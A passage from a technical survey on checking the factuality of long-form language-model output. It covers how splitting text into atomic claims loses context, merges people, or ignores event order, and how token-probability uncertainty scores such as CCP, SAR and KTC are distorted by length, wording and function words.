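VERIFY leaves out fewer relations than VeriFact because it extracts fewer, longer facts and so cuts fewer connections. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of VeriFact's three models, which may have favored VeriFact. A version of VeriFact that used only the other two models still had just 26.3% incomplete facts, so this bias probably explains little of the improvement.

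After annotators completed the facts by hand, an automatic checker gave 24.9% of them a different label. Far fewer were labeled as supported and many more as contradicted, which suggests that lost context usually makes an answer look more accurate than it is.

### Biographies that merge several people

Replacing "she" with a name doesn't settle who the claim is about if several people share the name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography by Llama-2-13b-chat in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a figure in American football. The biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact separately, even though no real person matches the whole description.

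As with Clovis and the first Carolingian king, no particular token is the false one. The death is wrong if the biography is about the swimmer, and the birth is wrong if it is about the footballer. Chiang and Lee's measure, D-FActScore, resolves this by grouping the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person, finding the real person who best matches each group, and checking the whole group against only that person's Wikipedia page. The score is again the share of supported facts. If six facts in a biography fit only the footballer and two fit only the swimmer, the group would match the footballer and score 75%. With four of each, the choice of person would be arbitrary, but the score would be 50% either way.

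Chiang and Lee tested how often models combine facts about different people with the same name. They collected 500 names, which an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia share. They gave models five retrieved passages about a name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People actually described |
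|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. The test was designed to make models merge people, and the models are old, so the gaps don't reliably indicate how often current models do this in ordinary use. They still show that a method can judge nearly every claim correctly and overrate the text.

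More elaborate checking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) computes each claim's probability from a network of entailments and contradictions. In one example, a claim's probability rises from 0.32 to 0.59 when a new document contradicts the one that had counted against the claim. The network links claims to documents and documents to each other, but not claims to each other. One document could therefore support Hanley's birth in 1936 and another his death in 1970, even if the documents are about different men.

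### True events in a misleading order

A text about one person can also mislead by presenting events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A rearranged version includes only events that happened but puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

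The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 sets of such texts, based on summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, treating each event as the next thing that happened and avoiding unnecessary connecting phrases. Human raters checked a sample of 200 of these texts and found that nearly all preserved the original events but changed the overall meaning.

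The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order:

shuffling = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of events. Ten events form 45 pairs. The easiest level reverses 80–90% of the pairs, or 36 to 40 of them, and the hardest only 5–15%, or 3 to 6.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether automatic methods gave the accurate summaries higher scores than the misleading texts. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing.

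| Method | What it checks | Average AUROC | AUROC at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single facts | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 0.559 | 0.557 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.635 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.642 | 0.586 |
| DoveScore | Single facts and the order of events | 0.653 | 0.579 |

FActScore does no better than chance because the accurate and misleading versions produce almost the same list of facts. GPT-4o-mini does much better when it reads the whole text than when it checks single facts, though still not well. Stronger models might judge whole texts considerably better, but a better checker can't help FActScore if its list of facts omits the order.

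DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own proposal. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. After checking each fact, it sorts the correct events by their order in the source and by their order in the text, and compares the two lists. The formula is

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and O is 1 minus the degree of shuffling. For a text with eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but with 7 of the 28 event pairs reversed, O is 0.75 and the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 0.80. FActScore would give the same text 1.00.

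This formula is weak because it counts every pair equally. If Amy's story had eight events and two descriptions, moving the violence from just before the breakup to just after the outing would reverse only two pairs. The score would be 0.94, even though the new order makes Amy seem to blame. This may partly explain why DoveScore does worse than the two whole-text judges at the hardest level. On average, it beats GPT-4o-mini given the whole text by only one percentage point.

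VeriFact's repair step would probably miss many of these errors too, since it looks for words that express a relation and the misleading texts use few of them. Chiang and Lee give an example where order doesn't matter, a statement that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link is absurd. DoveScore would treat both as correct descriptions and give full marks, while VeriFact could detect "because" and write the causal link as a separate fact.

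### The case for larger units

Another option is to keep related statements together. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose this in *MedSNIP* for medical answers, where a conclusion often depends on a test result or a patient's history. In September 2026 they published a benchmark of 276 answers in which human annotators had grouped 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 "snippets". If a reader could not check a claim on its own, the annotators merged it with the claims that supplied the missing context.

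The rule for causal and conditional chains is to merge claims connected by words such as "because", "due to", "requires" or "therefore". One answer says that doctors generally reserve clozapine for patients who have not responded to at least two other antipsychotics. Two further claims specify that one of these must be a conventional drug and the other a newer, second-generation one. Nobody can check "Patients must have failed at least one conventional antipsychotic" without knowing which treatment has this requirement, so the three claims form one snippet.

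The table gives F1 on false claims with GPT-5.4 as the checker. F1 combines the share of false claims that the checker flags with the share of flagged claims that are false.

| Type of content | Rule | Single claims | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of properties of one subject | Merge | 0.293 | 0.353 |
| Causal or conditional chain | Merge | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| Conclusion with its premises | Merge | 0.391 | 0.442 |
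| Standalone fact | Keep separate | 0.303 | 0.384 |
| Change of topic | Keep separate | 0.211 | 0.143 |
| Distinct facts about one subject | Keep separate | 0.586 | 0.642 |

Causal chains gain the most among the merged types. Standalone facts gain almost as much, although they contain only one claim each, because annotators also reworded the snippets to be clearer. To separate the effects of merging and rewording, Iqbal and colleagues reworded the single claims without merging them. Rewording alone produced 94% of the gain for the types that stay separate, but only 25% of the gain for causal chains.

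Some of the remaining gain may come from using F1 as the measure, because F1 tends to rise when false items are more common. Experts labelled 13.6% of the snippets false, compared with 6.5% or 10% of the single claims, depending on the kind of question. The same checker, catching half of all false items and wrongly flagging 10% of true ones, would have an F1 of 0.38 if 8% of the items were false and 0.47 if 13.6% were.

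As with whole sentences, a single verdict on a larger unit doesn't show which part is wrong. Iqbal and colleagues try to prevent this with rules that keep an isolated false claim apart from the true ones around it. But their annotators could see expert verdicts on every claim while grouping them, and a real system has to form the groups before it has any verdicts.

Their automatic method merged more than the annotators did, producing 1,578 snippets compared with the annotators' 2,524. About 12% of the automatic snippets mixed content that annotators had labelled true and false. The main results exclude these snippets, which removes the cases where merging is most likely to hide an error. The automatic snippets worked about as well as the human ones for GPT-5.4, but they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0.316 to 0.235. Larger units therefore seem worthwhile for causal reasoning with a strong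 checker, but less so for highlighting the exact mistake.

Even all the tokens in an answer may not be enough to determine what a recommendation claims, because the patient's details are in the question. For 124 snippets (4.9%), the annotators' verdict on the statement as general medicine differed from their verdict for the particular patient.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Decontextualization keeps the units small and adds the missing context to each one. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) also requires that the rewritten claim add as little as possible. Among the rewritings that keep the meaning, the preferred version is the one that the most documents can support.

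One example is the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The text is about a Swedish footballer who shares her name with another person, and "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to tell them apart. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but few documents about a medal would mention either, so the checker might reject a true claim for lack of support.

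Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. The rewrite added that the album is a compilation, so evidence that confirms the year but doesn't mention the type of album no longer fully supports the claim. They generated evidence with such gaps and counted how often a rewritten claim lost its support because of an unnecessary detail. This happened to 1.7% of the claims with SAFE's cautious rewriting and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. In a biography with 35 facts, that would be between one and three facts.

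Gunjal and Durrett also tested rewriting on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies of people with shared names. A checker's verdicts were right for 68.7% of the original claims. Accuracy rose to 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting, 74.7% with Gunjal and Durrett's method and 76.2% with the simple prompt. But the simple prompt also increased the average length from 7.6 to 15.6 words, and in a sample of 25 claims, 56% of its versions contained unnecessary information. SAFE's versions averaged 9.9 words, but 76% of those in the sample were still ambiguous.

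The added words also create a problem for confidence scores, because the model may never have computed probabilities for them. Suppose "She studied law there" is rewritten as "Ilse Marrant studied law in Vienna". When the model wrote "She", it computed a probability for "Ilse" as an alternative, but it never computed one for "Marrant" after "Ilse", because it hadn't written "Ilse". About half the words in the simple prompt's rewritten claims would be additions of this kind.

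Taking the missing probabilities from elsewhere in the text is unreliable. The model may have given "Ilse Marrant" a probability near 1 in the first sentence simply because the user had asked about her, and that probability doesn't measure the model's confidence that she was the one who studied law. Running the model again on the rewritten sentence would give a probability for every token, but these would be probabilities for text the model didn't write. A full name might get a low probability just because it sounds clumsy after the previous sentence.

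Liang and colleagues describe claim-level methods as working on sub-sequences of the output's tokens, but a rewritten claim may not be such a sub-sequence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) likewise assumes that each claim can be mapped to tokens in the original text. Fadeeva and colleagues look for these tokens only in the claim's own sentence. This does little harm if an earlier sentence states a condition on the claim, because the token probabilities in the claim's sentence already depend on it. If a later sentence denies the claim, however, the score would ignore the denial.

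Dentan and colleagues guarantee a mapping between claims and tokens by cutting up the original text, but the resulting pieces often can't be understood alone. A compromise is to keep each claim in both its original wording and a rewritten form that stands alone, as Walden and colleagues do for their annotators. A system could take token probabilities from the original and check the truth of the rewritten version. This works only if both versions make the same claim. If "she" refers to Marrant but the rewriter replaces it with "Marrant's sister", the system will compare the model's confidence in a claim about Marrant with the facts about her sister.

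The system could also ask the model whether the rewritten claim is true and use the probability of the answer "True" as the confidence score. Fadeeva and colleagues include this method, called P(True), among their baselines. It doesn't require matching the claim to the original text, so words added during rewriting aren't a problem, but it requires running the model a second time. The claim must also be rewritten correctly. If a splitter has turned "This is a myth" into a claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a low score would be right for that claim but would wrongly count against the text, which denied it.

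## How the mismatch distorts confidence computed from token probabilities

After a program matches a claim to its tokens, it must combine the tokens' scores into one score for the claim. With the simplest methods, this score depends on the claim's length and wording as well as on the model's uncertainty about the fact. Newer methods partly remove the effects of length and wording.

### Three simple rules

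Suppose a claim matches n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the token entropies at those positions are H₁ to Hₙ. Fadeeva and colleagues compare three rules:

product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

maximum entropy = the largest of H₁, …, Hₙ

Confidence is higher when the product is high and lower when perplexity or entropy is high. Perplexity is computed from the mean log-probability and equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. The table shows the geometric mean because it lies between 0 and 1, like the product. The entropies are calculated as if the model had only two options at each position.

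| Tokens in the claim | Product | Geometric mean | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 15 at 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 9 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The product falls from 0.59 to 0.21 only because the second claim is longer. Some penalty for length is reasonable, since a claim that gives a date, a place and a subject can be wrong in more ways than a claim that gives only a date. But every token lowers the product, including tokens that add no information. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), which proposes a method for short answers, cites this sensitivity to length and phrasing as one reason a claim spread over several sentences has no stable probability.

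The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it also reduces the effect of a single low-probability token. In the third claim, the model gave one token, perhaps the year, a probability of only 0.3. The nine high-probability tokens raise the mean to 0.88, almost the same as for the two claims with no especially low-probability token.

Maximum entropy picks out the doubtful token but leaves out all the others, so a claim with one such token scores the same as a claim with five. It also doesn't depend on which token the model chose. If two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 whichever one the model writes, although the second option should worry a reader much more.

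### Certainty after a mistake

A model computes each token's probability from the text so far, including any mistakes in it, so the tokens that follow a false word can have probabilities close to 1. Suppose a model writes that Marrant worked at an institute that never existed. The first token of the institute's name has a probability of 0.2, and the next six have 0.98 each because they are the most natural way to complete the name. The geometric mean for the seven tokens is 0.78, even though the institute is invented.

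Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested how well simple scores computed from token probabilities separate false tokens from true ones. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with the false stretches marked, and recomputed the token probabilities for four open models. For the first token of a false stretch, entropy reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, every score they tested was only slightly better than guessing. The typical false stretch was six to eight tokens long, so the scores barely separated most false tokens from true ones. The results for the first token also varied greatly from one answer to another.

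But looking only at the first token isn't a reliable solution. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines cases in which a model writes a wrong answer despite giving the right one a substantial probability. In about 80% of them, the first token still fitted the right answer and the model went wrong later. For example, if the right year is 1951 and the model writes 1953 digit by digit, only the last digit can reveal the error.

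Mistakes also affect later claims. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Hard questions could explain some of this by causing errors throughout an answer. But an experiment on a task about DNA also found that editing the earlier items directly affected whether later ones were correct. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a related pattern called snowballing, in which a model makes an error early and then generates fluent text supporting it, although it could identify the same statement as false in isolation.

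This distortion appears even within single sentences. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled errors in the words and short phrases of 157 ChatGPT biographies. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six. Scores based on token probabilities produced more false alarms early in the sentence and missed more errors late in it.

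### Three kinds of doubt in one distribution

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several next words:

1. It could make a different claim at this point, such as giving a person's year of graduation instead of their field of study.
2. It could word the same claim differently, for example by writing "art" instead of "painting".
3. It is unsure of the fact, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture.

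Only doubt about the fact is a reason to distrust the claim, but all three lower the probability of the chosen word.

The order of a list can distort confidence scores based on token probabilities. Suppose a model has complete confidence that Marrant studied botany, chemistry and law, and is equally likely to list them in any order. If it lists them in the order above, "botany" gets a probability of 1/3 because any of the three subjects could have come first. "Chemistry" then gets 1/2, and "law" gets 1 because it is the only subject left. A score based on these probabilities would rate the claim about botany as doubtful and the claim about law as certain, although the model's confidence in both is the same.

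### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to keep only the doubt about the fact. It asks how probable the chosen meaning is if the model makes this kind of claim at this point:

CCP = P(meaning | earlier text, kind of claim)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(meaning and kind of claim | earlier text) / P(kind of claim | earlier text)

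If each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim, the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. Both probabilities are then sums over words:

CCP = (total probability of words with the same meaning) / (total probability of words that make the same kind of claim)

To sort the words, the method uses an entailment model:

1. It takes the ten most probable words at the position. A word may need several tokens, so the language model generates whole words for this step.
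2. It puts each alternative in place of the chosen word, after the earlier words of the same claim.
3. The entailment model compares each new fragment with the original one.
4. A word labelled as entailment counts in both sums. A word labelled as contradiction counts only in the denominator, and a neutral word counts in neither.

Suppose a model writes "She studied painting", with these probabilities for the last word:

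| Word | Probability | Label | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.4 | the chosen word | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a word with the same meaning | 0.2 | entailment | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| sculpture | 0.1 | contradiction | – | 0.1 |
| abroad | 0.3 | neutral | – | – |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The CCP is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, compared with a plain probability of 0.4. Most of the apparent doubt was about the wording or what to mention. The method scores a whole claim by multiplying the CCPs of the claim's words.

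Assigning these labels correctly is harder than it looks in the table. "She studied painting" doesn't strictly contradict "She studied sculpture", because she could have studied both. If the entailment model labelled "sculpture" as neutral, the CCP would rise to 1 and no longer reflect the doubt about which subject she studied.

In the list of three subjects, though, neutral would be the correct label. Marrant studied all three, and the model's probability is split only over which to name first, so "botany" should score 1. If the probability were instead split over which one subject she studied, "botany" should score 1/3. The entailment model receives the same fragments in both cases, "She studied botany" and "She studied chemistry", so any label it gives them will be wrong in one case.

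### The 2024 tests of CCP

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. They labelled the claims with FActScore's automatic checker. The table gives the AUROC of each method for the English biographies.

| Model that wrote the text | CCP | Product | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
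| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

CCP did best with all four models, but none of the results is strong. The weak result for GPT-3.5-turbo may be partly due to OpenAI's software, which returned only five alternatives for each token. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

People also labelled 100 claims by Vicuna. On these, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the next-best score and 0.72 for FActScore's checker, which had access to Wikipedia. CCP did better than the checker without using outside sources, but only about 30 of the claims were unsupported, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

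CCP scored some true claims as more uncertain than false ones. For example, it gave an uncertainty of 0.28 to the true claim that Tiger Woods is a professional golfer, but 0.14 to the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which annotators marked false.

Fadeeva and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see what mattered. These results are for Vicuna, with the automatic labels.

| Version of CCP | AUROC |
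|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 |
| Entailment model receives only the two words | 0.64 |
| Entailment model receives the whole sentence up to the word | 0.59 |
| Function words scored like other words | 0.63 |
| Geometric or ordinary mean instead of the product | 0.65 |
| Lowest word score instead of the product | 0.64 |

Most of the differences are no larger than the margins of error, which were at least 0.03, but the loss from longer context stands out. When two long fragments differ in only one word, the entailment model tends to give more weight to the words they share and label the pair as entailment. This is a problem when a negation is far from the words it applies to, as in the long sentence about Madonna and Detroit, because only a longer context would include the "not".

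The size of the entailment model hardly mattered. A version with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

### When the method ignores "not"

The standard version of CCP gives every function word a score of 1, which treats the word as certain. It identifies these words using the English stop-word list from NLTK, a popular text-processing library. The list includes "not", which can reverse the meaning of a claim. *Stop words with NLTK*, a programming tutorial, describes stop words as having no meaning, which is roughly true of "the" but false for "not".

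Suppose a model is split evenly over whether Marrant received a degree. After "Marrant was", it gives "not" and "awarded" a probability of 0.5 each. If it writes "Marrant was not awarded a degree", the scores are as follows:

1. "Was", "not" and "a" are stop words, so each scores 1.
2. By the time the model reaches "awarded", it has already written "not", and few other words fit. Suppose "awarded" scores 0.98.
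3. "Degree" also scores 0.98.
4. If the name scores 1, the claim's confidence is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96.

The model had no idea whether the claim was true, but the only position that showed this was the one the method ignored.

If the model writes "Marrant was awarded a degree" instead, the uncertain word is "awarded", and its alternative is "not". The entailment model then compares "Marrant was awarded" with the unfinished "Marrant was not". If it labels them as contradictory, "awarded" scores 0.5 and the claim 0.49. If it labels them as neutral, "awarded" scores 1 and the claim 0.98. In that case, the confidence scores for the claim and its denial would add up to 1.94, when they should add up to 1.

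Several words on NLTK's stop-word list can change a claim, including "no", "nor", "not", "if", "or", "few", "before" and "after". A model could give equal probability to "She left Vienna before the war" and "She left Vienna after the war", and CCP would ignore that uncertainty whichever one the model wrote.

This problem doesn't show up in the average results. Ignoring function words raised CCP's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66, but biographies mostly describe what people did, so negated claims barely affect the average. Removing "not" and similar words from the list of function words would be an easy first step. The entailment model would then need complete sentences, because fragments such as "Marrant was not" have no clear meaning.

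### Weighting tokens by relevance

SAR, short for Shifting Attention to Relevance, gives each token a weight instead of dividing words into two groups. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, remove one token at a time and use a similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. They divide each change by the sum of all the changes to get the weights r₁ to rₙ, which add up to 1. The uncertainty score is

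−(r₁ log p₁ + r₂ log p₂ + … + rₙ log pₙ)

In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the ratio of mass to volume with "density of an object", and the token "of" contributes a great deal of uncertainty. If the four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, their geometric mean is 0.63. Weighting the words by 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 raises the mean to 0.84, because "density" now counts the most.

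In a test with conversational questions, Duan and colleagues found that most tokens had little relevance but together contributed most of the uncertainty. Across four models and two sets of questions, weighting tokens by relevance to correct for this raised the average AUROC only from 0.675, for the plain sum of log-probabilities, to 0.678. A separate part of the method, which scores an answer higher when other sampled answers resemble it, reached 0.727 without any token weights. This part needs several answers to the same question, so it can't score the claims in a single text.

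Removing one token at a time also works poorly for names. Yeh and colleagues give the example of "Santa Cruz". When only "Santa" or only "Cruz" is removed, the similarity model rates the sentence's meaning as nearly unchanged, so both tokens get low weights even though the name is important.

*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) handles wording differently, by grouping tokens with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) and adding up their probabilities. It also includes any token that matches the beginning of the text the model went on to write, which corrects for different ways of splitting the same word. This method requires only one answer and no entailment model. The risk is that rival answers, such as "botany" and "chemistry", could also have similar embeddings and be grouped together.

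### Kernel Token Contradiction

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replace the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Their method (KTC), published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. It takes the 24 most probable tokens at a position and looks up each one's most common neighbors, the tokens that most often come right before or after it in Wikipedia. Usually three to five neighbors are enough. Tokens with similar neighbors, such as "699" and "499", can replace each other in a sentence, which the method treats as a sign of contradiction. For each pair, it computes w = 1 − (shared neighbors / neighbors on the shorter list). If two tokens share three of their four neighbors, w is 0.25. If one token is the beginning of the other, w is 1, because the model could still write the rest.
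2. It treats the tokens as points in a network, with w as the strength of each connection, and computes how heat would spread through it. The formula is K = exp(−τ(D − A)), where the matrix A contains the connection strengths, D has each token's total connection strength on its diagonal, and τ is how long the heat spreads, typically 0.2 or 0.3.
3. It combines this with the token probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, by computing M = P^½ K P^½. Here P is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The method then divides M by the sum of its diagonal.
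4. The score is −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of M (the numbers that describe how strongly the matrix stretches space in its main directions).

If all 24 tokens contradict each other, no heat spreads and the score equals ordinary token entropy. If none do, heat spreads everywhere and the score is close to zero. The score is also low when one token has nearly all the probability.

Some extreme cases show a weakness in the formula. In each row of the table, two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the other 22 have almost none, and τ is 0.3.

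| Relations between the 24 tokens | KTC score |
|---|---|
| Every pair contradicts | 0.69 |
| No pair contradicts | 0.05 |
| Only the two likely tokens contradict each other | 0.08 |
| The two likely tokens contradict the other 22, but not each other | 0.65 |

In the third case, the model is evenly split between two contradictory facts, but the score is almost zero because heat can pass between them through the 22 unlikely tokens. In the fourth, the score is high even though the choice is harmless. The model would almost never write the unlikely tokens, but they have a large effect on the score. If the token were part of a price, most of the alternatives would be other numbers, so the first row describes that case better and the method should work well.

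Dentan and colleagues checked the Wikipedia statistics on word pairs. The average w was 0.86 for synonyms, 0.84 for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 0.57 for related words that can't replace each other without changing the facts, such as "France" and "Germany". It was appropriately low for pairs of months, at 0.24, but 0.83 for pairs of animals. The method may therefore detect doubt about a date more easily than doubt about a species.

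Most of the useful information still comes from the ordinary probabilities. Dentan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds many false claims with few false alarms. It was 0.452 with the probabilities alone, 0.404 with the Wikipedia network alone, and 0.476 with both combined.

### Results on MUCH

The most direct comparison of CCP, SAR and the simpler scores uses MUCH, the benchmark of short answers that Dentan and colleagues split into pieces using rules. The running times include the time spent splitting the text and are relative to the time the models took to write the answers.

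| Method | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.732 | 0.582 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

CCP ranks the pieces best, with a gain of 0.035 over token entropy, but it more than doubles the running time. Fadeeva and colleagues measured only 3–8% extra time for CCP, without counting the time to extract and match claims. The two teams used different hardware and different texts, so the extra time seems to depend heavily on the setup.

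Length and function words may also have distorted the simple scores less here than in a biography, so there may have been less to correct. The pieces are short, and every method left out stop words. Leaving out stop words also means that no method in the table used the probability of "not".

With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true pieces, CCP finds 48% of the false ones. About 30% of the pieces in an average answer are false, so out of 1,000 pieces CCP would flag about 144 false ones and 70 true ones, and two in three flags would be right. If only 10% of the pieces were false, it would flag 48 false ones and 90 true ones, and about one in three flags would be right. CCP would seem much less useful with a more accurate model, even if CCP's AUROC stayed the same.

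Dentan and colleagues designed KTC to give fewer false alarms. They tested it on 698 hand-labelled answers by 16 models, taken from MUCH and Mu-SHROOM. KTC had an average precision of 78%, compared with 69% for CCP, when each method was judged only on its highest-scoring pieces, up to the point where it had found 20% of the false ones. This means that about 78% of the pieces KTC flagged were false. KTC added only 5.7% to the running time and didn't need a graphics processor.

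This lead is less impressive than it looks, and KTC's speed is a more dependable advantage. Plain token entropy reached 70% in the same test, so CCP wasn't the closest competitor. Dentan and colleagues had also chosen the best 8 of 30 KTC settings using the same answers (they reported CCP at its best setting too). When they applied the chosen settings to 4,673 other MUCH answers with automatic labels, the lead disappeared: KTC scored 93.5% and CCP 93.7%. They point out that a few wrong labels can have a large effect at such high precision. That may be part of the explanation, but choosing the settings on the test data probably also helped KTC in the first test.

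Over the full range of thresholds, CCP still ranked the pieces slightly better than KTC on the hand-labelled answers, with an AUROC of 0.691 compared with 0.680.

### False alarms on correct names

Token scores do much worse on the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled. Their dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 words and phrases, such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking", and 15% of them are false. They averaged the token scores over each phrase. The table uses probabilities from Llama3-8B and gives precision and recall at the threshold that best balances them.

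| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

At this threshold, CCP flags almost every phrase. Its precision of 0.15 equals the share of phrases that are false, so a flagged phrase is no more likely to be false than one picked at random. The other methods also produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

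Focus, the best method, scores only names, numbers and other key words. It raises a word's doubt score if the model attended to doubtful words while generating it. This helps with errors late in a sentence. In one biography, Focus flagged "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" as an error because of the earlier false phrase "Ukrainian club", whereas the later words looked correct from their token probabilities alone. However, this rule also raises the scores of correct words that follow doubtful ones. Focus often flagged correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale".

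Names cause false alarms because many different names can fit the same place in a sentence. A model may have learned that an actor appeared in *A Bronx Tale* and still give the title a low probability, because it could have mentioned any of a dozen other films.

Some of Focus's advantage probably comes from the labels. Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so a method that never flags them gets many easy cases right. Focus also needs the model's attention weights, which the fast software that most companies use doesn't provide. Dentan and colleagues left it out of both their comparisons for this reason.

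HalluEntity may also make token scores look worse than they are, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies but the probabilities came from 17 other models. Llama might give a true sentence a low probability only because it was more likely to generate something else. Fadeeva and colleagues avoided this kind of test because they expected it to give biased results. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones, and the choice of scoring method mattered more.

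### Which faults remain

The corrections deal best with wording and function words, and worst with errors that the probabilities don't reveal.

| Fault | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Different wordings divide the probability | CCP, KTC and token clustering | Wrong labels, or misleading word statistics |
| Function words add doubt | CCP ignores them and SAR gives them little weight | CCP also ignores "not", "before" and "if" |
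| The model could have made another claim | CCP drops neutral alternatives | No label is right both for a choice between facts and for a choice of order |
| Long claims get low scores | SAR's weighted average | CCP still multiplies, so ten content words at 0.95 give 0.60 |
| Words after a mistake look certain | Focus passes doubt forward | False alarms on correct words |
| The model is confident and wrong | None of these methods | The whole problem |

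*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible way to separate ignorance from a free choice between true claims. The method makes several small random changes to a model's weights and compares the resulting next-token distributions. The entropy of the average distribution measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate distributions leaves the uncertainty due to differences between the altered models' predictions.

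Suppose one version gives "botany" 0.9 and "law" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The total entropy is 0.69, the average entropy is 0.33, and the difference of 0.37 suggests that the model hasn't learned the fact. If both versions give each subject 0.5, the total is again 0.69 but the difference is zero. A model that has learned both subjects and is equally likely to name either one first should produce this second result.

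Zhang and colleagues add up these values over all tokens to judge whole solutions to mathematics problems, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for single claims in a biography. *IUQ* instead asks short questions about each claim and computes entropy from the tokens of the answers, which avoids most of the effects of length and order in the original text.

None of these methods would catch a misconception that the model learned from its training data. There would be hardly any doubt for CCP or KTC to isolate, the altered versions in TokUR would probably agree, and the model would give the same wrong answer to a short question about the claim.

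## Reading confidence from a model's internal activations

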